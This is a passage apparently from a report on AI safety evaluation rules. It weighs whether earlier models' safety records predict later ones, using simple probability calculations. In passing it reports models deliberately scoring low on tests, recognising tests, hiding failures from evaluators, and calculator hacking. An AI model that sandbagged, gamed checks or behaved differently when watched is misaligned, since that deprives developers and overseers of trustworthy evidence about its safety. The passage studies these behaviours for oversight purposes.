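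| Greater tendency to misbehave | No trigger | Disqualifies the model if the developer knows or has grounds to suspect it | Outside the report's scope |
| Deliberately low test scores | No specific check before the frontier stage | Evaluations must minimise the risk of deception | Developers check for it |

All three work best when new models are simply more capable. They are weakest when a model with ordinary scores has become more inclined to misbehave, and trait-based predictors are also most likely to miss this change. A developer can reduce this weakness by testing some random conversations directly even when a rule doesn't require it, as with the 560 conversations for the model inside the population.

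### Whether a good record is evidence

These rules all assume that the safety of earlier models is evidence about the safety of the next one. The best argument for this is that successive models share most of their data, methods and safeguards, and that developers correct the errors they find. For example, GPT-5.2's rates predicted GPT-5.4's fairly well. Attacks in the simulated hacking exercises also became rare in the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5, although this may be partly because the models recognised the test.

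Sceptics reply that corrections don't always last. Calculator hacking, for example, was more common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2. Their main argument is about failures that require more capability than any earlier model had. The record of earlier models is evidence that the next one is safe only if that record would probably have looked different had the danger been real. Earlier models can't show these failures, so their record will be free of them whether or not the next model is dangerous.

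Suppose that every release has the same unknown chance of a serious failure, and that all values of that chance are equally likely at the start. Each release without a serious failure is then some reassurance about the next one. After *n* such releases, the chance that the next one has a serious failure is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 14% after five releases and 5% after nineteen.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the next ten releases will reach a level of capability at which a serious failure is unavoidable, and that each release is equally likely to be the first to reach it. The chance for the first release is 5%. After five safe releases, the chance for the sixth is 5/75, or about 7%. The safe releases show that the level was not reached early, but they also make the next release slightly more likely to reach it.

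Those who trust the record can answer that dangerous abilities seldom arrive without warning. Developers see weaker versions of a failure first, and with the method of Jones and colleagues they could watch the probability of eliciting a failure rise before one occurs. This is a good answer for behaviours that somebody is already measuring, as long as the model doesn't hide them in tests, but it is much less reassuring about failures that nobody has thought of.

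The dispute is easier to settle for a particular behaviour, because a developer can often find out why earlier models behaved well. A result of zero is weak evidence about a more capable model if it reflects practical obstacles, as GPT-5.5's did in the simulated hacking exercises. It is much stronger evidence if the earlier model could easily have attacked but declined to.

A developer should therefore count only the earlier models that had the ability and the opportunity to fail in the relevant way. If none of nineteen models attacked but only three could have, the first calculation gives the next model a 20% chance of failure, not 5%. Three calibration models are also too few for a useful conformal bound, so the developer should treat the new model as outside the population for that behaviour.
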